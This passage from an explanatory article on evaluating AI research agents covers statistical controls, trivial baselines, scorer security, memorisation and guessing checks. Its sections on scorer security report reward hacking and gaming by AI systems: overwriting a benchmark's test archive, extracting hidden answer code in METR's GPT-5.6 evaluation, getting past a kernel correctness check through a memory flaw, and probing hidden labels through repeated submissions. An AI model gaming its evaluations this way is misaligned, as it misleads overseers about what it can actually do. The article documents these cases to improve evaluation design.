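If there is no effect, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the e-value averages exactly 1. POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive tests, like a gambler who stakes all their money on each of a series of fair bets. The gambler's expected wealth never grows, so the chance of ever having ten times the starting amount is at most one in ten. POPPER can therefore stop and accept a hypothesis as soon as the product reaches 10, while keeping the false positive rate to at most 10%.

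In a published example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a molecule that immune cells use to communicate. The numbers match κ = 0.5, which makes the e-value 0.5/√p. The first test had a p-value of 1.0, which gives an e-value of 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088, which raised the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, but the final product implies that it counted as an e-value of 0.5. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047, which brought the product to 30.8, and POPPER accepted the hypothesis. An unsuccessful test halves the product, which makes the threshold of 10 harder to reach. A single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 or lower to reach it by itself.

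The guarantee depends on assumptions that the agents may violate. Each test must follow from the main hypothesis, so that the test has no effect to find if the hypothesis is false. The agents must also choose each test without already knowing what the data show. The second assumption is doubtful for public databases, because a language model may have read about their contents in training.

Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of their data. The table shows their results for interleukin-2, from 50 hypotheses tested on shuffled data and 20 hypotheses that a large gene-editing experiment supports. ReAct is a general method in which a model alternates between reasoning and running code. It lacks POPPER's statistical safeguards. The model was Claude Sonnet 3.5 unless the table names another.

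| System | False findings on shuffled data | Supported hypotheses accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 8.2% | 58.0% | 7.1 |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 34.0% | 89.7% | 2.6 |
| POPPER with an older way of combining p-values | 26.4% | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| POPPER with o1 | 3.1% | 33.6% | 10.8 |
| POPPER with Claude Haiku 3.5 | 78.0% | 83.5% | 1.1 |
| ReAct | 0.0% | 1.0% | not defined |

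With Claude Haiku 3.5, the system used the same formula as with the other models but accepted almost as many false hypotheses as true ones. The formula limits false findings only if the p-values are valid and the tests are relevant, and a weak model does not reliably produce either. Even with the stronger model, misread p-values were the most common cause of failure, accounting for 35.9% of failures in the researchers' error analysis. Another 17.2% came from tests that did not follow from the hypothesis. The relevance check was also slightly lenient, rating 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis, while human raters passed 77%.

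The 8.2% also covers only findings due to chance. It excludes errors like the earlier false positive about gene regulation, because shuffling removes the real associations that lead to them. Fa and Culjak note that POPPER has so far used only existing databases, although its design would allow physical experiments. Switching a gene off in living cells would test what it regulates much more rigorously.

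### Catching an agent that always says no

An agent that answers no to every question would pass any negative control. ReAct nearly did this on the interleukin-2 data, where it made no false findings but accepted only 1% of the supported hypotheses. It would look like the best system in the table if the systems were judged only by false positives.

A positive control detects an agent that always says no. The evaluator adds an effect of known size to data that otherwise contain none, and counts how often the agent finds it. In the pump project, the evaluator could shuffle the labels and then mix a faint whine into the recordings labelled "failing". The agent would have to find the whine under the same rules as in the negative control.

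If the planted effect is very large, any agent will find it, and the control will reveal little about whether the agent can detect subtler effects. It is better to plant the smallest effect that would be worth finding, then vary its strength to see where the agent starts to miss it. The likelihood ratio is the share of planted effects the agent finds divided by the share of false findings in the negative control.

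Rewolinski and colleagues did something similar with their 11 datasets. They replaced the real outcome with an artificial one in which the other columns explained a chosen share of the variation and random noise made up the rest. The noise was three times as large as the signal when the share was 10%, and about ten times as large when it was 1%. With no signal, every dataset failed both checks. As the signal grew, the agent's scores generally rose and the overlap with noise fell. The exceptions were the questions about affairs and dyslexia, which asked about an effect in one direction when the signal went the other way, so lower scores were correct. The agent was therefore not answering no to every question, though the researchers ran it only 25 times for each dataset and signal strength.

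When the standard of comparison was data in which a signal explained 1% of the variation, instead of pure noise, the football and mortgage datasets no longer passed both checks, because the agent tended to answer yes even to that weak signal. In a large dataset, such a small effect can be statistically significant. A user who needs an effect big enough to act on should therefore compare the agent's answers with those it gives on data with a trivial effect.

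In Fa and Culjak's experiment with vitamin D and depression, two agents reached opposite conclusions, partly because their instructions steered them towards different analyses. The first agent had to account for the design of the survey and adjust for factors such as income, education and smoking. The second had to ignore the survey design, adjust for little more than age and sex, and restrict the sample, for instance to people with a college education. If an agent's first result was in the wrong direction, it could try one more analysis. The experiment shows that defensible analyses can disagree, but it is weaker evidence of what agents do when they choose their analyses freely.

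A negative control would be the right check on the first agent, which reported an association with a p-value of 0.0006. The evaluator would shuffle the vitamin D levels among the participants and run the agent again with the same instructions. The agent would probably rarely get a p-value that low, because even 85 independent analyses of pure noise have only a 5% chance of producing one. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. A more likely problem is that people with low vitamin D differ in other ways that affect depression, which the shuffle would not detect.

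The second agent, which found nothing, needs a positive control. If the evaluator planted an association as strong as the one the first agent estimated, the second agent's analysis would detect it only about 36% of the time, judging by the width of its 95% range.

### When the noise is too clean

Shuffling every column independently can make noise easy to recognise. In the shuffled data on affairs, a person's age is unrelated to how long they have been married, so some people may appear to have married as small children. An agent could notice that the data are artificial, or see that nothing correlates with anything and safely answer no. A false hypothesis about real data is harder to reject, because the data contain many other relationships that an agent can mistake for the one in question. Rewolinski and colleagues suggest that future controls preserve the relationships among the explanatory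 columns, which an evaluator can do by shuffling only the outcome. For some claims it is better to keep the data and replace the agent's selection, for example by comparing the genes it picked with random sets of genes.

Even a more realistic shuffle cannot detect an answer that is stable but biased. For example, an agent whose pump detector relies on the microphone's hum would pass both checks. The agent's answers on the five datasets that passed could have the same problem. An overlap of 0.000 shows that the agent found a consistent pattern in the student ratings, but not that beauty caused the higher ratings. Rewolinski and colleagues accept that consistency is not sufficient, yet they say that users can place reasonable trust in the agent's yes in these five cases. That claim is too strong for a question about cause and effect.

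A benchmark of claims about brain scans gives an idea of how much a simple shuffle can miss. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, built NeuroClaimBench, a collection of 489 claims with the data needed to test them. It includes 150 negative controls, each with a deliberate flaw that should stop an agent from reporting the claim:

- In 42 controls, the groups being compared come mostly from different scanning sites, so a difference between scanners can look like a difference between brains.
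- In another 42, someone has run many tests and picked a significant result without correcting for the number of tests.
- In another 42, the diagnoses are randomly shuffled.
- In 21, the sample is too small.
- In the remaining three, the effect did not appear again in a second group of people.

The researchers gave the same statistical results to several methods for deciding whether to report a claim. A single GPT-5.5 judge correctly withheld 71% of the controls. A panel of three GPT-5.5 reviewers, adapted from an agent called NeuroClaw, withheld 77%. A fixed rule adapted from the VERITAS system withheld 62%, and a simple rule that accepted any result significant in every group withheld 72%.

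The averages combine flaws with very different acceptance rates. Each of the four methods accepted between 79% and 100% of the claims with mismatched scanning sites. These claims made up 95 to 98% of all the mistakes by the two GPT-5.5 methods and the significance rule. The significance rule accepted about one of the other 108 controls. An evaluator who had only shuffled the diagnoses would have concluded that these three methods made almost no mistakes. The GPT-5.5 judges accepted the claims with mismatched sites even though they had seen the statistics linking the scanning site to the group.

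The researchers' own system, CONFIRM, takes the decision away from the language model. The model writes an analysis plan, which the system locks before reading the outcome data. Fixed code then runs the analysis and checks five things: the number of tests, differences such as those between sites or scanners, the sample size, whether the result holds under other reasonable analyses, and whether it appears again in new data. The strictest version of CONFIRM withheld all 150 controls, and the most lenient withheld 97%.

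This result was largely predetermined because the controls violate the requirements that CONFIRM checks. One of its checks rejects any claim whose analysis ignores a measured difference in site between the groups. The test shows that the code works and that the other methods lack an important safeguard, but not how CONFIRM would handle a flaw its designers had not anticipated, such as an unmeasured difference between the groups.

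The advantage mostly disappears on 46 claims from the published literature. The strict version of CONFIRM accepted 48% of the claims that the literature supports and 13% of those it does not. The NeuroClaw panel had the same rates, and the significance rule accepted 52% and 13%. Only 15 of the 46 claims lacked support, so 13% is two claims, and the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 40%.

A withheld claim may still be true. CONFIRM withheld a claim that the fluid-filled spaces in the brain are larger in older people, because the analysis did not account for which version of a program had processed each scan. When the language model added the program version to the analysis, the claim passed every check and held up on data that Wei and colleagues had set aside.

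Those set-aside data also test CONFIRM better than the designed controls do, because CONFIRM's checks did not determine the outcome in advance. The researchers retested 65 claims that the strict version had accepted and 144 that it had withheld. The effect appeared again for 41 of the accepted claims (63%) and 22 of the withheld ones (15%). CONFIRM's approval was therefore informative, but more than a third of the claims it approved did not replicate.

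## Scored tasks and independent recomputation

Retesting claims on data the system has not seen, as Wei and colleagues did, requires a new analysis for each claim. Developers who want to compare many agents usually set a task with a numerical score instead, such as making a program faster or a classifier more accurate, and have another program grade the results. Kirgis and colleagues point out that automatic scoring makes an evaluation objective, repeatable and cheap, but only suits tasks where someone can define success in advance. It leaves out much of research, such as choosing hypotheses and deciding what evidence would settle them.

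An agent can also get a good score without doing the work. Suppose an evaluator turns the pump project into a scored task, in which the agent must write a program that labels 1,000 recordings with at least 90% accuracy. If 950 of the pumps are healthy, a program that labels every recording "healthy" passes with 95%. If the maintenance log is on the agent's computer, the agent can copy the answers from it. And if the agent can submit as often as it likes, it can adjust its program until it fits those 1,000 recordings and no others.

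The evaluator can guard against all three. Running the "always healthy" program before the agent starts would show that the pass mark is too low. Keeping the log and the grading program on another computer would prevent copying. Running the agent's final program on recordings the agent could not access would show whether it works on other pumps.

### Trivial baselines

A trivial baseline is a program that cannot have the ability being tested. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried an agent that does nothing on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent answers requests and changes records in a database. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the grading program checks that the database has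 not changed. The do-nothing agent also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent that used GPT-4o. On the retail tasks, it scores only 6%.

This makes other scores on the airline tasks hard to interpret. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists GPT-5 at 30%, o3 at 20% and DeepSeek R1 at 10% on 50 of these tasks, all below the score for doing nothing. These models may still have completed some of the possible requests and lost points by wrongly granting some of the forbidden ones. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, or 27 of the 50 tasks. If 19 of the 50 were impossible, it completed between 8 and 27 of the other 31, or 26% to 87%. Reporting separate scores for possible and impossible tasks would remove the ambiguity.

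Other baselines are worth running besides an agent that does nothing. Some τ-bench tasks only check whether the reply contains certain text, so an agent that outputs the entire database passes them. For other tasks, an evaluator might try an agent that guesses at random or always gives the same answer.

Zhu and colleagues also recommend running a program that is known to solve the task, because a broken task can make agents look worse than they are. In OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks no longer worked because the websites had changed. This lowered the best open-source agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant ability or could not pass at all, and seven had grading that could count a failure as a success or the reverse.

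### Keeping the scorer out of reach

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs, stored its tests in a password-protected archive on the computer where the agent worked. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the archive's contents without the password. It could substitute a test that always passes and score 100% without completing any jobs.

Training can encourage this behaviour. Developers often train models by rewarding them for successful results, and NIST, the US government's standards agency, warns that a model can then settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. This is known as reward hacking. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* that under ordinary instructions, agents exploited the evaluation more often on open-ended research tasks (30.5%) than on narrow ones (2.9%).

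If an agent does gain access to the scorer, the evaluator has to decide how to count the affected runs, and that decision can matter more than anything else about the result. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

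| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes 270 hours as nearly seven working weeks. 11.3 hours is about a day and a half of work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

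Each way of counting runs in which the model cheated has a different weakness. Such a run does not show whether the model could have solved the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability. Counting it as a success measures how well the model can get a passing score rather than how well it can solve the task. Discarding these runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. It would also bias the estimate upwards if the model mostly cheated on tasks it could not solve.

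The standard method seems the most sensible for deciding what work to delegate to the model, although it corrects only for the cheating METR detected. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

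### The AI CUDA Engineer

Recomputation means someone other than the agent runs the agent's final product and measures the result again. In February 2025, outsiders did this for the AI CUDA Engineer, a system from Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist. The system rewrote machine-learning operations as kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip. A kernel scored well if it ran fast and produced the right output. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the company's original claim that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

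Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar flaw in KernelBench, the benchmark for such programs. The flaw left the correct answers in the chip's memory, where a kernel could read them. Reading an answer can be much faster than calculating it, so a kernel that did this could appear far faster than it was.

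Sakana admitted the problem within days. It apologised, said it had made its evaluation more robust and promised to revise its paper, according to the statement reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*. David Ha, its chief executive, said that preliminary results put the true gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That would make the kernels 1.1 to 2 times as fast as the ordinary code.

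The correctness check was still inadequate after the memory flaw was fixed. KernelBench tested each kernel on random numbers but never changed the size of the input or its arrangement in memory, so a kernel that worked for only one arrangement could pass. Zhu and colleagues re-examined Sakana's kernels under more varied conditions and found that the original test had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

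New inputs are useful only if a wrong program would fail on them. For example, the ReLU operation replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If all the test inputs are negative, a program that always outputs zero will pass, no matter how many there are.

### Agents that improved a training method

The Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, from Anthropic, is a more careful attempt to score research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents an open problem about supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. A small, weak model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The agents had to find a training method that would make the strong model perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Their score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

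PGR = (A_student − A_weak) / (A_ceiling − A_weak)

Here A_student is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model, A_weak is the weak model's accuracy, and A_ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak model's accuracy were 60% and the ceiling were 80%, a student with 70% accuracy would have a PGR of 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents, all using Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight-hour days for a week would have worked 112. The agents could also invent new methods instead of only tuning existing ones. They made real progress on the score, but the result is a poor measure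 of how they compare with researchers who have the same time and freedom.

Wen and colleagues kept the correct labels off the agents' computers. The agents sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned only a score, but they could do this as often as they liked. Some agents tried many random starting points for training and kept whichever scored best. Others worked out individual labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the company disqualified entries when it caught agents gaming the setup. Wen and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge that unlimited scoring turned their test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. They report that only a very strict limit, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours, would have stopped the gaming.

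Anthropic tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming data that the agents had not used to develop them, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods themselves. Anthropic reports that the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on programming. The gain was therefore not just an artefact of repeated scoring on the chat data, though its size depended heavily on the task.

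Wen and colleagues used one of the agents' methods to train a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's own systems, but the result improved by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the research post identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data, so how the best method would do at that scale is unknown. In August 2026, Anthropic reported better results from a follow-up on ten kinds of undesirable model behaviour, such as deception. In that study, the agents' best methods worked on tests withheld from the agents and on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had worked with.

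The study also shows that held-out data expose a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on them. When agents worked directly on the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak model. Wen and colleagues had set aside harder problems from a different source to catch methods that did not generalise, but shortcuts like this one passed because the same pattern held in those problems.

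### Problems that almost every attempt fails

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that nobody had settled by August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones as the most interesting and apparently difficult. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two. The other four models settled none and scored zero, as would an agent that does nothing.

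One of the conjectures, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. Powers of two such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved the conjecture, but the successful attempt in the scored run cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it.

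Two successes are too few to rank the models. If all five were equally able, two solutions would still come from the same model about one time in five. The repeat attempts are more convincing. Astra solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, each time for less than $300. Each of the other models had failed at both problems.

Epoch AI, the organisation behind the benchmark, also gave Astra larger budgets and different setups. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures in at least one attempt, including the two from the scored run. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the scored run. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures solved none of them.

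Publishing the failures lets readers estimate how often a model succeeds, but companies that announce solutions often leave the failures out. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI acknowledged failing on other major problems but did not disclose how many it had tried. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. That total can't be compared with Astra's two, because it counts solutions found with any budget and any amount of human help.

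### What a machine-checked proof settles

Models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel can check every step. Adamczewski and Bloom used another program, Comparator, to stop models from cheating this check. Comparator runs in a separate container that the model cannot reach, and it accepts a proof only if the statement and the definitions it relies on are identical to the evaluator's copies, the proof adds no assumptions beyond Lean's standard ones, and the kernel can verify the whole proof from scratch.

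If these programs work correctly, an accepted proof settles whether the formal statement is true, regardless of the number of attempts. That number matters only for claims about the model's ability or the cost of a solution. Other benchmarks of open problems rely on weaker evidence. HorizonMath, for example, accepts a proposed formula if its value matches a known number to high precision, and needs a language model to reject answers that just contain the known number.

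Epoch AI assumes that Lean has bugs but expects them to cause very few false passes. A mistranslated problem is a more likely source of error. Of the 68 formal statements, 50 came from existing collections and AI wrote the other 18. Bloom reviewed those 18, but Epoch AI said at launch that errors might remain and that it was looking for more expert reviewers.

An earlier project shows how much the translation can matter. Its agent settled nine formal statements drawn from seven Erdős problems, but according to Adamczewski and Bloom it unambiguously resolved only four. One of the other problems used the word "density", which has several mathematical meanings. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third.

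Lean also cannot assess whether a theorem matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out in its report on the ten results that OpenAI announced in August. Bloom tried to address this in advance by choosing only problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a leading journal. But he and Adamczewski caution that a small variation on a known method can solve a famous problem, and that experts may need time to tell whether a proof contains a new idea.

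A failed attempt is much harder to interpret than an accepted proof. The model may have had no solution, or it may have found one and run out of money while translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another well-known Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, its written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove a deep result that the written version could cite.

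## Research questions with a known but withheld answer

Few research questions have answers that a program can check step by step, as Lean checks a proof. For the rest, an evaluator can give an agent a question that people have already answered, withhold the method and the result, and compare the agent's conclusion with the published one. Researchers call this rediscovery. In reproduction, by contrast, the agent has the paper and tries to repeat its analysis.

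*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) turned 30 recent papers about the behaviour of language models into rediscovery tasks. A language model first arranged each paper as a tree, with the broad question at the top, narrower questions below it and single experiments at the bottom. The researchers then picked an experiment behind one of the paper's main findings and gave the agent the question one level above it, along with the datasets and the metric. In one task, the agent had to design its own experiment to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant passage appears in a long text. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the passage is at the beginning or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

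### Scoring a conclusion claim by claim

To compare two conclusions written in ordinary prose, a language model splits each into separate claims and decides which ones match. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match the published finding, and recall is the share of the published claims that the agent found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

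Suppose the published finding has three claims: accuracy is high when the passage comes first, high when it comes last, and lowest when it is in the middle. An agent reports that the first position is good, that the middle is worst, that larger models do better, and that short questions are easier. Two of its four claims match, so its precision is 50%. It found two of the three published claims, so its recall is 67% and its F1 is 57%. Without the last two claims, its precision would be 100% and its F1 would be 80%, so those claims lower the score even if they are true.

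Wang, Bai and colleagues checked the automatic scoring against human judgement and found good agreement, with an F1 of 89. But the check they describe in detail covers only how the program splits a conclusion into claims, and it looks slightly generous. In one example, an agent had reported that accuracy recovered a little when the passage came last, which is a third of the published finding. The program left this out and instead listed a recommendation to put important material first, but the human annotator still counted the two as a match.

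### Low and erratic scores

Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest average F1, 46.7. OpenAI's Codex scored 41.9 with GPT-5. OpenHands, an open-source agent, scored 37.9 with GPT-5 and 31.9 with the smaller o4-mini. Most of the runs date from August 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best current agents can do.

Each agent attempted each task three times, often with widely varying results. On a task about whether models can tell that they are being tested, Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which fits two perfect scores and a zero. On another, about whether the order of premises affects a model's reasoning, it averaged 33.3 with the same standard deviation, which fits one perfect score and two zeros. A single run on either task could have made the agent look excellent or useless.

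*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, gives agents more help but has a much stricter pass mark. It contains 461 tasks from 51 machine-learning papers. For each task, the agent receives the question, an outline of the method and incomplete code. It succeeds completely only if its design, code and conclusion are all correct and the code runs. The best agent, OpenHands with o3-mini, did this 0.5% of the time, apparently in two of the 420 tasks for which the researchers ran its code.

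The agent would have scored much higher, at 21.0%, on its conclusions alone. Only 2.9% of its implementations were both correct and executable, so it probably reached many of its correct conclusions without a complete working experiment. Tests that grade only the conclusion, such as FIRE-Bench, cannot detect this.

The 0.5% figure is now mainly of historical interest. The 2026 conference version of *EXP-Bench* still gives it, and no one appears to have published a full run with newer models. In *PersonaScienceBench* (2026), the most recent work to use the tasks, agents only have to design an experiment, so their scores are not comparable with the 0.5%.

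### Remembering the answer

The published study may be in a model's training data. This leakage can make a rediscovery task worthless as a test of research. Suppose the question about failing pumps came from a well-known paper, which found that they whine. An agent could build a useless detector and still report the right conclusion by repeating the paper's finding.

An agent's log may not show that it recalled the answer instead of working it out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes tests in which an agent had to find which parts of a neural network perform a particular task. When the researchers asked Claude to list the parts without running any experiments, it recited a published analysis, including the exact location of each part. They warn that memorisation is easy to overlook without an explicit test for it.

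Famous studies are probably the riskiest choice. *ReproBAIT* (2026) reports 72 attempts by agents to rebuild three AI tools for biology. A model searched the transcripts for details that the agents could not have found in the materials they received. It found clear signs of recall in seven attempts and possible signs in another 17. Of these 24 attempts, 17 involved the same tool, the protein-design program PMPNN.

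The obvious remedy is to use studies published after the model's training cutoff. Wang, Bai and colleagues compared scores on papers from before and after the cutoff, separately for easy, medium and hard tasks.

| Agent | Difficulty | F1 on earlier papers (tasks) | F1 on later papers (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| OpenHands with o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
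| OpenHands with o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

The comparison showed no consistent advantage for earlier papers, but with so few tasks in each group, it could easily have missed one. GPT-5's 21-point drop on the medium tasks is what memorisation would produce. The comparison also leaves out Claude Code, the agent with the best score.

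The researchers also argue that an agent that remembers a paper must still write and run correct code to recover its finding. But the score depends only on the final conclusion, so an agent could get credit for a remembered finding without correct code. The agents could also have looked the papers up online, because the relevant websites were not blocked. The researchers inspected the logs and found no agent that had done so.

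Using new studies helps only temporarily, since the next model may have been trained on them. Evaluators can also disguise the question by renaming the substances, datasets or variables. If the task called the pumps "devices" and the whine "feature 17", the agent would be less able to connect them with a paper in its training data. But it would also be less able to use legitimate background knowledge, such as how worn bearings sound, and it might still recognise a famous dataset from the numbers.

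### Guessing without experiments

An evaluator can measure the false-pass probability directly by asking the same model for its conclusion without letting it run anything. This detects correct answers that the model reaches by informed guessing, as well as those it remembers.

Wang, Bai and colleagues do not report such a run, which makes the 46.7 hard to interpret. The model's experiments contributed much less if it could score 40 by guessing than if it could score only 10. Some of the questions seem easy to guess. The one with the highest average score across the four agents, 75.5, asks whether adding model-written detail to simulated people systematically makes the simulation less accurate, and the answer is yes. The second highest, at 71.4, asks how a language model's errors snowball, which presupposes that they do.

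In *ReplicationBench*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did test guessing, though on reproduction tasks. Their agents received 20 astrophysics papers with the key values removed and had to recover those values from the data. The researchers then took away the agents' ability to run code and required a best guess for every task, both with and without letting the model reason first. The table shows whichever guessing rate was higher.

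| Model | Score with code | Score by guessing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18% | 2.5% | 7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 5.1% | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 5.4% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 6.0% | 2.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 8.1% | 2.3 |
| o3 | 16% | 8.3% | 1.9 |
| o4-mini | 14% | 8.0% | 1.8 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that leakage is not a concern because every guessing rate is below 9%, but o3 and o4-mini could get about half of their scores by guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score, but a correct answer from GPT-5 was better evidence that the model had done the calculation. Guessing is probably easier on FIRE-Bench, because its answers are often directions or comparisons, such as "worse", rather than exact figures, such as "864,268 stars".

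Removing the values from the papers was also necessary. When Ye and colleagues left them in, some agents copied them, often after failing to do the calculation, and raised their scores by 15 to 20% or more.

A similar check works for tasks whose answer is a formula. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives a model only a description of the variables and asks for the formula five times. It counts the formula as recalled if at least three attempts have the same structure as the published one. An evaluator could run this check on candidate tasks and drop those that the model can answer without data.

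### Worlds with a different answer

An agent can't rely on remembering a published result if the result holds only in an invented world. *DISCOVERYWORLD* (2024) is a virtual environment with 120 tasks in which an agent forms hypotheses, runs experiments and acts on its conclusions. Human scientists found the tasks difficult but solvable, while the agents of the time failed most of them. Those results are too old to describe current agents. An invented world also follows rules its designers wrote, which are probably simpler than those of a real laboratory, so an agent that scores well may not do as well in real research.

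Wan and Zhu (2026), in *TwinLab-Bench*, tried to combine an unfamiliar answer with realistic data by simulating real laboratories for 52 tasks. The agent being tested receives what the laboratory knew at some point in its work and describes the experiments it wants to run. A second AI agent returns the recorded result if the real laboratory did that experiment, and otherwise usually calculates one with a program fitted to the laboratory's data. The score depends on whether the tested agent reaches the conclusion the laboratory later reached and whether it obtained evidence for that conclusion. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45.0 out of 100.

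Wan and Zhu tested in three ways whether agents could pass from memory. When they allowed no experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-flash passed none of the tasks, but this was partly predetermined because the scoring rewards evidence from the agent's own experiments. In the second, more informative test, Opus 5.5 had no tools. It could not recall the published conclusion for any of the 52 tasks and worked out the answer for only two, which suggests that guessing would produce a false pass about 4% of the time.

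For the third test, they changed the hidden facts of a laboratory but kept the agent's instructions and starting materials the same. A model that relied on memory would give the published answer, which was now wrong. In eight of the ten cases that allowed a verdict, the agent's conclusion matched the new facts. This is strong evidence that its experiments determined its answer, at least in those cases.

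The simulated laboratory can also leak the correct answer, because the AI that plays it knows what the answer is. Wan and Zhu audited 7,808 of its replies and found one that revealed part of the answer without the judge noticing. They also found that Opus 5.5 failed most often because it accepted an explanation without testing it against the alternatives. In one task, a test for sugar in oysters gave readings about 30% too low. The agent checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but it never tested the one-microlitre sample transfer, which was delivering only 70% of the intended amount.

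### Matching the published number by luck

An agent that neither remembers nor guesses the answer can still reach it for the wrong reason. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in astronomy in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*. Their agents had the paper they were reproducing, but the same problem applies to rediscovery.

The paper, published in 2022, measured how widely a population of old, metal-poor stars is spread around the centre of the Milky Way. Its answer was about 2.7 kiloparsecs, where one kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years. The agents found the same general pattern but could not reproduce the number, because the paper's description left three choices open:

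- which of three definitions of the star sample to use
- whether to exclude the part of the sky close to the plane of the galaxy
- whether to correct a small systematic error in the measured parallaxes, the shifts in a star's apparent position from which astronomers calculate its distance

Together these choices give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses. The researchers fixed all 12 in advance and ran every one. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one was close to 2.70.

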